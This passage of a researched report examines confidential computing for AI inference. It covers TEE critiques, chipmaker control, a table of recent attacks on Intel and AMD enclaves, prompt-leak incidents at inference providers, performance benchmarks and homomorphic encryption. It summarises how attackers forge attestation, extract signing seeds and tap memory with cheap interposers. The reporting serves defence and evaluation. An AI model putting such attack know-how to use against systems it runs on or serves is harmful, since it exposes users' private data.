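Cheap models can also become less available. The House chairs warn that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Weights a company has already downloaded keep working, but the company may not get the next version. DoorDash said replacing one deeply embedded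 model could take up to six months.

A company that runs its own model may not need a TEE, but this substitute for secure computing creates demand for provenance. Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and sell it under another name, so customers may still want to know where a model came from. Bot Mutiny reports that the public learned which base model Cursor had used only after an independent developer identified it. The House chairs therefore recommend a provenance standard for models and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components inside a product.

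### What messaging users lose

Critics argue that private inference gives WhatsApp users too little protection. End-to-end encryption prevents the company that relays messages from reading them, even if that company is dishonest or under a court order.

In September, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published a critique titled *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. In it, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue that end-to-end encryption helps give users a mathematical guarantee against the company that runs the service. They accept that nobody can guarantee what happens to a message once it reaches a phone, and they worry less about AI features that run entirely on the device. The conflict arises when a feature needs a company's server, because the phone then has to send out messages that the encryption was supposed to keep between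 the participants.

Mallory Knodel, who works on internet policy, contrasts end-to-end encryption, which is designed to rely on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve, with a TEE, which is designed to rely on hardware. Someone who steals an encrypted message from WhatsApp's servers has only scrambled text, but someone who controls a server with a TEE has a machine that decrypts the message internally, and needs only one usable flaw to read it. Both methods also depend on the companies that supply the hardware and software, so in practice encryption doesn't rely on mathematics alone.

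The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, published a similar critique of Meta's system. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* argues that confidential cloud computing has shaky foundations, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. Meta, which the TEE is supposed to keep out, owns the service, employs the engineers and can spend years looking for a way in. The paper's minimum condition for AI in private chats is that it run on the user's own equipment, and Knodel likewise recommends local processing whenever possible.

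For simple features, running the model on the user's phone is a realistic alternative. A model with four billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up two gigabytes, which fits on a recent phone and may be enough to summarise a group chat. Harder requests still need a server. A member who asks a server to summarise the chat sends it everyone's messages, including those of people who didn't choose to use it. WhatsApp has a setting that blocks this, but someone in the chat has to turn it on.

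The EFF's objection is much weaker for ordinary chatbots, because their conversations were never end-to-end encrypted. Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes how most connected devices before about 2011 uploaded data in readable form, exposing it to hackers, subpoenas, warrants and the platforms' own commercial uses. Most chatbot conversations are still exposed like this. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that Meta now uses the same TEEs for Incognito Chat, a private mode for its chatbot, and has announced Side Chat, which will bring the chatbot into WhatsApp conversations. Incognito Chat is more private than the ordinary chatbot, but Side Chat will make a WhatsApp conversation less private than it would be without AI.

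### Who decides which software to trust

TEEs also shift power to chipmakers because, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains, they separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. If Intel, AMD or NVIDIA signed a certificate for a fake chip, the customer's check would still succeed. If one of them withdrew its certificates for an older chip, services that require valid ones would stop working on that chip, even if it was sound.

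Attestation can also work against the owner of a device. A hospital that checks a rented server decides which software to accept, but when a website checks a visitor's phone, the website or the phone's platform decides. *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (Doctorow, 2026), from the EFF, criticises an experimental Google system that will let companies block people who use independent versions of Android, many of whom chose that software to avoid trackers and ads. The same method could shut out people who run their own AI models. If banks accepted AI assistants only from machines with approved software, an open-weight model on a home computer might fail the check, however safe it was.

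European governments also want to keep control of their data and services when American companies supply the technology, a goal they call digital sovereignty. A 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that American providers store abroad. Confidential computing seemed to offer a way around this, because a provider that can't read the data can hand over only encrypted files. But SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, question whether it can deliver true sovereignty. Customers still have to trust the chip maker, and research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can redirect a connection to a different machine despite a valid attestation.

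Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, so a European ministry that uses TEEs in an American cloud still relies on companies under US law. TEEs do reduce its exposure, since forcing a chip maker to sabotage its own security is much harder than ordering a cloud company to copy a file. But a TEE can't stop an American provider from cutting off the service. An open-weight model on a European server avoids that risk, though the server probably contains American chips too.

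### What the substitutes cannot do

Defenders of TEEs reply that nobody can download the best closed models, so a hospital that wants one still has to trust an outside operator or use a TEE. But if an open-weight model writes discharge summaries well enough, the hospital gains little from using a better one for that task. Progress in AI can therefore increase demand for TEEs by making closed models more useful for the hardest work, and reduce it by bringing more routine work within reach of models that anyone can run.

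Advocates of trusted execution environments (TEEs) reply that an intruder hasn't signed a contract and a dishonest employee may ignore one. A working TEE blocks access before any harm occurs. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* adds that someone who doesn't feel safe asking an AI about a worrying symptom may not ask. Sales figures don't record those unasked questions, so millions of people accepting ordinary terms doesn't show that the terms do them no harm.

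More than one party can also check attestation, as with Apple's two roots of trust in Google Cloud, which reduces dependence on any single company. Outsiders can examine the software too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that auditors found several flaws that compromised the service's privacy model before it launched, and that Meta fixed them. But *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* concedes that users can't yet fully verify any private AI cloud. Extra checkers also don't help if they all rely on the same chip maker's signature, and they don't help the person with an independent version of Android, because the website still chooses whose check to accept.

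## Whether the hardware holds against those who run it

A TEE is meant to keep out the people who run the machine, even though they have the administrator's password, control the software that starts the computer and can open the case. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published more than ten ways to defeat the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors. The makers can patch attacks that use only software, and have patched most of them, but they mostly can't patch attacks that use a device attached to the memory. In the known leaks from AI services, however, attackers found easier ways in than breaking the hardware.

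### What cheap memory encryption leaves out

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, a scrambled form that is useless without the key. Strong memory encryption can also vary the ciphertext, so that the same data looks different each time the processor writes it. It can provide freshness too, which lets the processor confirm that it is reading the latest version and not an old copy that someone has put back.

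Intel's first SGX chips had both, but only for about 100 megabytes of memory. Covering a whole server is much harder, because varied ciphertext needs a counter that changes with every write. Processors handle memory in blocks of 64 bytes, so a server with one terabyte has 2⁴⁰ ÷ 2⁶ = 2³⁴ blocks, or about 17 billion. At eight bytes each, their counters take up 137 gigabytes. That is too much to keep inside the chip, so the counters have to sit in the same memory that an attacker might tamper with, and the processor needs more counters to protect them. If each counter covers eight in the level below, there are about a dozen levels, so in the worst case one read from memory requires about a dozen more.

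Designers gave up both properties so that TEEs could cover large memories at a tolerable speed. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) explain in *Heracles* that AMD's encryption varies the ciphertext by location, so the same text looks different at two addresses. But the same text at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a hospital's program stores a patient's latest test result, positive or negative, at one address. Someone who sees the ciphertext change from A to B and back to A can't decrypt either, but knows that the third result matches the first. If they learn any one of the results, they can work out the other two.

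In a doctoral thesis, Wilke used such repetitions to extract information from AMD's SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV. Intel's designs stop other software from reading the ciphertext, whereas SEV-SNP originally let other software read it but not write to it. AMD has since added an optional feature that hides the ciphertext from software. Neither restriction stops someone who taps the wires between the processor and the memory.

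Without freshness checks, an attacker can make the processor accept old data. If a program changes an employee's access from "allowed" to "revoked" and the attacker stops that change from reaching memory, the old value stays there and decrypts without an error. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on this gap, which exists in SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and the newer form of SGX.

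### Eight breaks in fourteen months

The physical attacks in this table use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and current servers use DDR5. The host is the machine's own software, including the hypervisor.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment cost | Loss | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
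| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Key that signs attestation reports | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | Under $50 | SGX memory, SEV-SNP attestation | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical, plus the operating system | Under $1,000 | Secret keys, including some that sign attestation reports | Out of scope, no fix planned by AMD |
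| StackWarp (January 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host | None | Control of programs inside a protected virtual machine | Updates since July 2025 |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host and its start-up firmware | None | Memory and attestation | Firmware updates |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Brief physical access, plus control of the host | $159 | Memory and attestation on TDX, less on SEV-SNP | Out of scope |
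| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host and its start-up firmware | A graphics card or similar device | Memory and attestation | Firmware dated August, with updates for server makers due in December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host | None | Data held inside the processor, including a disk-encryption key | Updates dated August, with more due in November |

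Equipment for attacking server memory has become much cheaper. Researchers once put the price of equipment for tapping it at around $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail team used off-the-shelf electronics costing less than $1,000, and Keysight (2025) puts the Battering RAM board at under $50. These figures exclude skill and labour.

Physical attacks have also become harder to notice. TEE.fail only observed memory traffic, and the attacker had to slow the memory down so that second-hand lab equipment could keep up. DDRop works at full speed and changes what the processor reads. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it is the first active attack of this kind to work on DDR5.

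### What patches can fix

The software attacks all exploit something the operator still controls. StackWarp uses an undocumented processor setting that affects programs inside a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes how researchers used it to recover a secret key from a single faulty signature. Skyfall exploits data that the processor fails to clear when a virtual machine doesn't start properly.

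Fabricked and Mior attack the start-up of the whole server. A security processor inside AMD's chip fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. AMD's design relies on that processor's writes reaching the table, but the operator's software can redirect them, so start-up appears to succeed while some of the protection is missing. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior gave its researchers access to a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, even with AMD's ciphertext hiding turned on. The researchers tested only one processor model.

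Overlapping teams at ETH Zurich found Fabricked, Mior and two similar attacks. *RMPocalypse* (2025) affected every AMD processor with SEV-SNP, and *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) also made the security processor write the wrong values. AMD can fix each flaw, but four in little more than a year suggest that the start-up design is fragile and that more will follow. The table lists no software-only attacks on Intel, which may partly reflect where researchers have looked.

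A patch protects a customer only if the operator installs it, so attestation has to show which firmware version a machine is running. AMD does this with a chain of hashes. Each chip contains a secret number, the root seed, and derives a different signing key from it for each firmware version. In simplified form, the key for version 10 comes from the seed hashed 245 times, and the key for version 11 comes from the seed hashed 244 times. Anyone with version 11's hashed seed can hash it once more to get version 10's, but nobody can reverse a hash to go from 10 to 11. A machine running old firmware therefore can't sign as if it were running a newer version.

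This works only while the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it using only software from an EPYC Milan processor, part of AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP. With the seed, they could sign a valid report for any firmware version, including ones that AMD had not yet released.

AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD adds in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* that firmware has blocked this first step since 2021. But the operator controls which firmware is installed, and can go back to an older version without this block, extract the seed, and sign reports that claim the latest version. A customer who requires the latest version would see nothing wrong.

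### One leaked key

An attacker who has the signing key from one chip can produce valid reports on a computer with no protection. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on SGX, and received the master secret that its machines share. The TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel report with nonsense measurements, and its signature passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Both cases come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain with TEEs.

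A leaked CPU key also undermines the protection of AI models on GPUs, as SecurityWeek notes in its coverage of TEE.fail. The prompt is readable in the CPU's confidential virtual machine before it reaches the GPU. An attacker with the key can run an ordinary virtual machine instead, forge the CPU's report and attach a genuine GPU. The customer sees two reports that pass verification and sends the prompt to a machine the attacker can read. Blackwell's encrypted memory doesn't prevent this, because the attacker reads the prompt before it reaches that memory.

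The diversion flaw that Sardar's team at TU Dresden found in 2026 makes a leaked key more useful to an attacker. A customer's device checks a server's attestation while setting up an encrypted connection. The attestation shows that some genuine TEE is running the right code, but not that it is the machine the customer meant to reach, so it has to be tied to the connection. According to SC Media, the researchers tested seven ways of doing this, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a good server's attestation while the customer encrypted data to a different machine. The flaw affects Meta's private inference for WhatsApp, among other systems.

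An attacker may therefore not need to enter the provider's guarded building. They could open a second-hand server with the right kind of chip at home and get the key from it, though they would still have to intercept the customer's connection.

A leaked key is hard to replace. An AMD firmware update produces a new signing key from the same root seed, so a thief who has the seed can calculate the new key too. AMD can stop vouching for the chip, but only if somebody notices the theft. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, a factory reset gives a machine with Intel processors a new identity. Customers can then reject reports under the old identity if the operator has signed a statement naming the machines it controls. But someone who can get back to the server can repeat the attack.

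### What the makers promise

Intel and AMD reply that their TEEs don't protect against physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD cites an older technical paper that excludes such attacks and says it plans no fix for TEE.fail. Both companies responded the same way to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. New software couldn't easily close the gap, because the memory encryption is built into the chip.

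The reply is consistent with the makers' technical documents, but sellers often describe confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, whose technicians have physical access to the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that DDRop needs only brief, one-time physical access, after which the attack runs entirely in software. The person with that access could be a technician or contractor, someone who handles the server during delivery, or an official with a legal order. A customer who accepts the makers' limits still has to trust the provider's physical security and staff.

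The limits that makers set on what their hardware protects against don't exclude the software attacks. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, and the Mior team both attacked through the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's security model treats as untrusted. AMD also sometimes fixes flaws it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from late 2025 for one such flaw, and the company calls these updates an extra layer of defence.

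Dionna Glaze, who worked on the firmware for Google's confidential virtual machines before moving to Apple in 2025, has suggested a more modest goal. Quoted in the Ritual engineer's essay, she says it is a bad idea to stop trusting the cloud company entirely, since no layer of security has ever been perfect. In her view, the purpose is to make it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data. The published attacks weaken that claim much less. One administrator can carry out an order to copy a file in a few minutes, but an order to tap a server's memory requires equipment, specialists and several people who might talk.

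### Remedies

Large cloud companies guard their data centers well. Google's have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would struggle to get an interposer into one, but an insider with access to the racks might manage it, since the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. The guards work for the operator, so they don't protect customers if the operator is the attacker.

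A ledger of approved hardware protects against attackers who use their own machines. Apple keeps one for the Google servers in its private inference system, so a device can refuse a valid report from an unlisted machine. Intel has designed a general version, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines carried no such signature at the time, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get a report that looked the same as one from Google's servers. Intel had not yet released the tools for its version, and AMD had no equivalent.

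Several blockchain projects support Proof of Cloud, a registry of the chips each provider holds. People verify the entries in person, which is slow because they have to check every processor. The registry also records only who controlled a machine when it was listed. Someone may have opened the case since, so the operator has to combine the registry with seals and inspections.

Two roots of trust help only if an attacker has to defeat each one separately. On a server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, which appears to have two, a stolen CPU key can expose the prompt even if NVIDIA's key is safe. Apple's rule is stronger because it applies to each sensitive component, so someone who extracted the CPU's key would also need to get past a second chip. A person with enough time at the server might still do both.

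Intel's TDX has an optional mode that checks memory more strictly. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines. But it would still let attackers forge the start-up measurement of a virtual machine they launched themselves, so a malicious program could pass as a trusted one. A full fix would need a new chip that restores freshness, which requires counters and extra reads. GPUs are better protected in one respect, because their main memory sits in the same package as the processor and leaves no slot for an interposer.

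Software that looks for added devices is less promising. Some servers check at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory, which is a sign of tampering. Battering RAM evaded this check by staying inactive until it was over. A drop in memory speed could have revealed TEE.fail, but not DDRop.

### What leaked in practice

Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes how HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested in 2026 whether AI services keep prompts private. From July to November, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts containing unique web links, passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud. Each secret appeared in only one request to one provider, so if anyone used it, the team knew which route had leaked it.

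At least three hosting companies leaked prompts to attackers. In the most serious case, the thieves took a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the thieves almost certainly copied those too. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that all three companies did not know of the theft until Dragos told them.

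The test also found leaks that involved no break-in. Some resellers logged prompts and passed them to people who used the planted secrets. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked for no data collection or no retention. These results weaken the case for relying on a provider's promise to delete prompts.

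The test prompts went through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many models. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 model endpoints, some as a precaution. It said its own systems had not been breached.

Reports disagree about which providers OpenRouter removed. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, and adds that a fourth company, Atlas Cloud, withdrew its models voluntarily. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* names the same three, but both articles draw on a report by BleepingComputer. Miller writes that they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala.

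Phala is on both lists. Miller also found that OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but sent none after 11 November. Phala was therefore almost certainly removed, but the identity of the other two is still unsettled.

Together AI, Phala and Novita have published explanations, which ENTER.CO summarises. Together AI said an AI coding agent had exposed a password-like credential on GitHub, and an outsider had used it to download stored prompts from June and July. Novita said a routing mistake had sent some requests to the Chinese developer MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November. Phala said an attacker had compromised a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. All three said they were tightening their controls and advised users who might be affected to replace any secrets in their prompts.

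Phala sells only TEE-based inference, so its case matters most here. According to Miller, the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. An independent developer had earlier reported that Phala was running customers' traffic through software in such a mode. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. A strict attestation check before each prompt would probably have exposed the bypass, but customers who go through a reseller often leave that check to someone else.

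NEAR AI, another provider of private inference, had a different failure the same month. Its TEE was switched on, but a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models inside it, let an attacker execute code there. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker could have viewed requests on one server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded the account details of about 100 users. NEAR AI patched its servers and said it would examine the software inside the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

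NEAR AI had never set an administrator password for SGLang's control functions, and only a separate program protected them from outside requests. Volunteer reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for the service, pointed out the missing password in August, before the attack, but they missed a second flaw in the separate program that let the attacker through. Publishing the code helped people find part of the problem, but nobody acted on it in time.

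A third case is Venice, which resells private inference from NEAR AI and Phala with what it calls end-to-end encryption. The key for encrypting the answer travelled outside the protected part of the message, so an insider at Venice, or someone who broke into its servers, could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, one by Miller, had missed this flaw since March.

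None of these cases involved an interposer or a stolen chip key. That is weak evidence that nobody uses them, since customers could not detect an operator tapping its own memory. It is better evidence of what attackers try first. For most customers of a small provider, a missing password is currently a bigger danger than a $159 interposer.

### How AI changes the odds

AI makes mistakes like these easier to find. In October 2026, an attacker used ARTEX, an AI agent framework for security testing, to break into Chainstack, which runs blockchain servers. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) reports that the attacker entered through a test dashboard that still had its default password and reached the company's live systems three days later. That breach did not involve TEEs, but Cybernews reports that attackers who stole Dragos's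 planted secrets also had ARTEX in their toolkit.

AI could also help people find flaws in the chips. Shen and Qin started from a 2021 AMD security notice that gave almost no technical detail, and worked out the flaw by reverse-engineering the firmware. Old notices from every chip maker are similarly vague, and AI agents can do much of this analysis. Defenders can use the same agents to review each new release before attackers see it.

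The effect of AI agents on security depends on whether defenders can fix the flaws the agents find. Finding more software flaws may leave the software safer once patches are installed, but a hardware flaw lasts as long as the chip. If AI leads to such a flaw being found in a server's first year of service instead of its fifth, the server is exposed for four more years.

Cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes without stealing the key, also advanced quickly in late 2026, partly through AI. AMD's attestation reports, Intel's standard attestation and NVIDIA's H100 all use ECDSA, a signature scheme that relies on a hard problem about elliptic curves. No published method can forge these signatures on today's computers, but a large quantum computer could. A practical method would be worse than any attack in the table, because anyone could calculate a chip's secret key from its public one without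 going near the machine. A chip maker's root key would be the best target, since whoever had it could certify chips that don't exist.

Makers could replace part of this system in chips they have already sold. The root seed in an AMD processor is a 256-bit secret rather than an ECDSA key, so new firmware could in principle use it to derive a key for a different signature scheme, and AMD could issue new certificates. But the first program that runs when the chip starts cannot be changed, and it checks the signature on the firmware that follows. If that signature scheme were broken, attackers could get their own firmware accepted, and the owner would have to replace the processor.

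## What protection costs and how widely it is used

Running a language model inside a TEE can reduce a server's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. Most of the difference comes from software that companies can fix, so slowness is no longer a good explanation for low use. The cost of the specialists, checks and newer chips that a TEE requires is harder to estimate, and these requirements probably discourage more companies than slowness does.

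### Speed with the protection on and off

The usual measure of how much protection slows a model is throughput, the number of tokens a server produces each second. *Confidential LLM Inference*, by Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, reports that protection reduced the throughput of a small model, Llama2 7B, by 4.4% to 7.5% on one H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud. The loss shrank as batches and prompts grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

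*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses. Wang and colleagues work for Anonym, a Mozilla company, and tested one H100 rented from Google Cloud. Throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper gives the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected throughput, which shows how much extra hardware a company needs to make up the loss. Users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first word of an answer. With protection on, the larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40, so a company that tests only under light load could buy too few servers. Wang and colleagues did not record GPU activity, so the cause is unclear.

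*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential AI, covers the newer B200. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 3% of its performance on eight well-configured GPUs and 1.5% on four. But Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39% on a single GPU with the standard version of the serving program SGLang. NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0 to 7.5% on the still newer B300 with improved software.

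| Study | GPU | Model | Throughput lost | Do the authors sell the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4 to 8% | No, but Intel supported the work |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0%, 17.5% | Not the hardware |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5 to 3% | Yes |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 34 to 39% | Yes |
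| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 to 7.5% | Yes |

The lowest figures come from companies selling the technology. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, and Confidential AI sells a system that runs on them. Confidential AI also benefits from a high figure for standard software, because that makes expert help look worth buying. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) gives the low figures some support, reporting losses of at most 3.2% and 6.7% on an H100 with two other serving systems, even with its own added layer that keeps users' data separate. None of these studies independently repeats the tuned Blackwell tests.

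### Where the time goes

A protected GPU computes at nearly full speed once data is inside it. The delays come from sending it data and commands and from moving data between GPUs.

On the B200, about one CPU core encrypts the data passing between the CPU and each GPU, which limits transfers to roughly 10 gigabytes a second. Loading 150 gigabytes of weights would therefore take at least 15 seconds, but this happens only at start-up. The weights then stay in the GPU's memory, and prompts and answers are much smaller.

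Protection causes a larger slowdown when the CPU sends commands to the GPU. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and each step of the model adds one token to every answer. The CPU sends a series of commands for each step, and Asad and Grunseid found that protection adds about 12.3 microseconds to each command. In one test with eight requests in the batch, a step needed about 185 commands, so protection lengthened the step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds and reduced the server's throughput by about a third.

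A larger batch makes each step longer without adding many commands. If the step took 20 milliseconds unprotected, adding the same 2.28 milliseconds would reduce throughput by only about 10%. Engineers can also record a sequence of commands once and then trigger it with a single command. In a simplified test, this reduced the protected GPU's extra time per step from 141% to 4%.

The 34 to 39% loss arose instead because the GPU had to wait while SGLang copied each new token back to the CPU. Without protection, the GPU works on the next step during the copy. With protection on, the share of time it was busy fell from 74% to 57%. Moving the copying to a separate worker fixed this. With that and other patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU typically lost about 1%, and 6.5% at worst. The standard releases did not yet include the fix, so a company that installs one and switches on protection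 could see the higher loss.

Larger batches do less to offset the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs, because they also give the GPUs more data to exchange. Encryption reduces the bandwidth of the links between B200s by 11 to 18%. If the GPUs spend 20% of their time exchanging data and encryption makes the exchange 15% slower, the whole job takes 3% longer, whatever the batch size. This probably explains why the loss in NVIDIA's test grew from 2.0% with four simultaneous requests to 7.5% with 128, then fell to 4.6% with 256.

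Splitting a model across fewer GPUs reduces this traffic. With protection on, MiniMax-M2.7 running on four GPUs kept 94% of its eight-GPU throughput. Longer answers also reduce the proportional loss, because the exchanges that protection slows most happen while the model reads the prompt. On eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. A service that classifies emails in a few words would therefore lose proportionally more than one that writes reports. Training exchanges data constantly, and protection made it 11 to 13% slower in the better configurations.

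### A fleet of 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a company rents 10,000 GPUs at $3 an hour each, or about $263 million a year. If protection reduces throughput by 3%, the company needs 10,000 ÷ 0.97, or about 10,309 GPUs, to do the same work. The extra 309 cost $8 million a year. If protection reduces throughput by 35%, the company needs 10,000 ÷ 0.65, or about 15,385 GPUs, and the extra 5,385 cost $142 million a year. With the larger gap that Wang and colleagues measured, 21.1%, the company would need 2,110 more GPUs, which would cost about $55 million a year.

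Tuning the software to cut the loss from 35% to 3% saves this company about $133 million a year, enough to pay more than 250 engineers $500,000 each. A company with ten GPUs would save about $133,000, which might not pay for one engineer. Large providers can therefore offer private inference cheaply, while small providers are better off buying a tuned system than building one.

The calculation also assumes that the extra GPUs are available. IT Home reports that OpenAI was still acquiring confidential computing capacity in November 2026 to expand its test of Private Inference.

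### Costs that benchmarks leave out

Many companies own GPUs that can't protect data in use. NVIDIA's A100 is one example, so its owners have to rent or buy newer GPUs to get that protection. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of their H100 at about $30,000. At that price, replacing 1,000 A100s one for one would cost $30 million, though fewer H100s could do the same work.

A company with modest needs could instead run a small model in a CPU's TEE. Chrapek and colleagues found that protected GPUs cost up to twice as much per token as protected CPUs when batches were small. The CPUs' cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128.

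Protection requires specialists to manage attestation, encryption keys and the rules for who may see which data, and such specialists are scarce. ABI Research's *Hardware-Defined Security* lists this complexity among the main factors limiting sales. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) adds that each chip maker has its own incompatible design. Engineers who use a confidential virtual machine still have to connect it to a verifier and a key server, and repeat some of that work for another maker's chips.

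Protected mode also makes performance problems harder to diagnose. Engineers usually diagnose a slow program by recording what the GPU does, but NVIDIA disables its recording tools in protected mode because the recordings could leak data. The standard timer for GPU tasks can also return negative durations. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in an abnormal state.

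Attestation requires continuing work, because almost every software update changes the hashes that customers should expect. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments of Intel and AMD TEEs to see whether an outsider could link the attested hash to published source code. In 88 cases, the developers did not supply the code, a reference to compare it with, or either one. The researchers tried to compile the code for the other 27. Seven produced the right hash from public instructions, and three more did so after the developers supplied further information. The researchers could not link the hash to published source code for the remaining 105 deployments, or 91%.

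Some of the causes were trivial, such as a compiler writing the current date into the program. But 10 of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed said they did not prioritise or even consider this kind of checking. Most of the sample came from a public list of SGX projects, so newer AI services may do better. Where the hash can't be reproduced, customers bear the cost of a TEE and still have to take the developer's word for what it runs.

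Isolation as strict as SL5 would also slow research, an effect that no benchmark measures. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that researchers would wait for approvals, lose access to the newest models and be unable to export large results. Safety research might suffer most, because much of it involves experiments on the most capable model available. AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, expects that no company would accept such a delay on its own.

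### Cryptography in place of trusted hardware

Two cryptographic methods could replace parts of a TEE without relying on a secret key inside a chip. The first, homomorphic encryption, lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The user keeps the key, so an operator who taps the server's memory cannot read the data.

Homomorphic encryption is still very slow for language models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to process a 128-token prompt, about 100 words, with Llama-3-8B. This took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, before the model generated any output. At $3 per GPU-hour, the single-GPU run costs about 8 cents, or $615 per million tokens. Ordinary services charge a few dollars or less per million tokens for a model this small.

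The method is improving fast. TurboFHE ran BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, in 24.6 seconds on one A100, compared with 602 seconds for the earlier system whose design TurboFHE follows. Another gain of that size would cut the time for the short Llama prompt to about four seconds. Even then, the user would have no evidence that the server had run the right model, because homomorphic encryption does not by itself protect against tampering.

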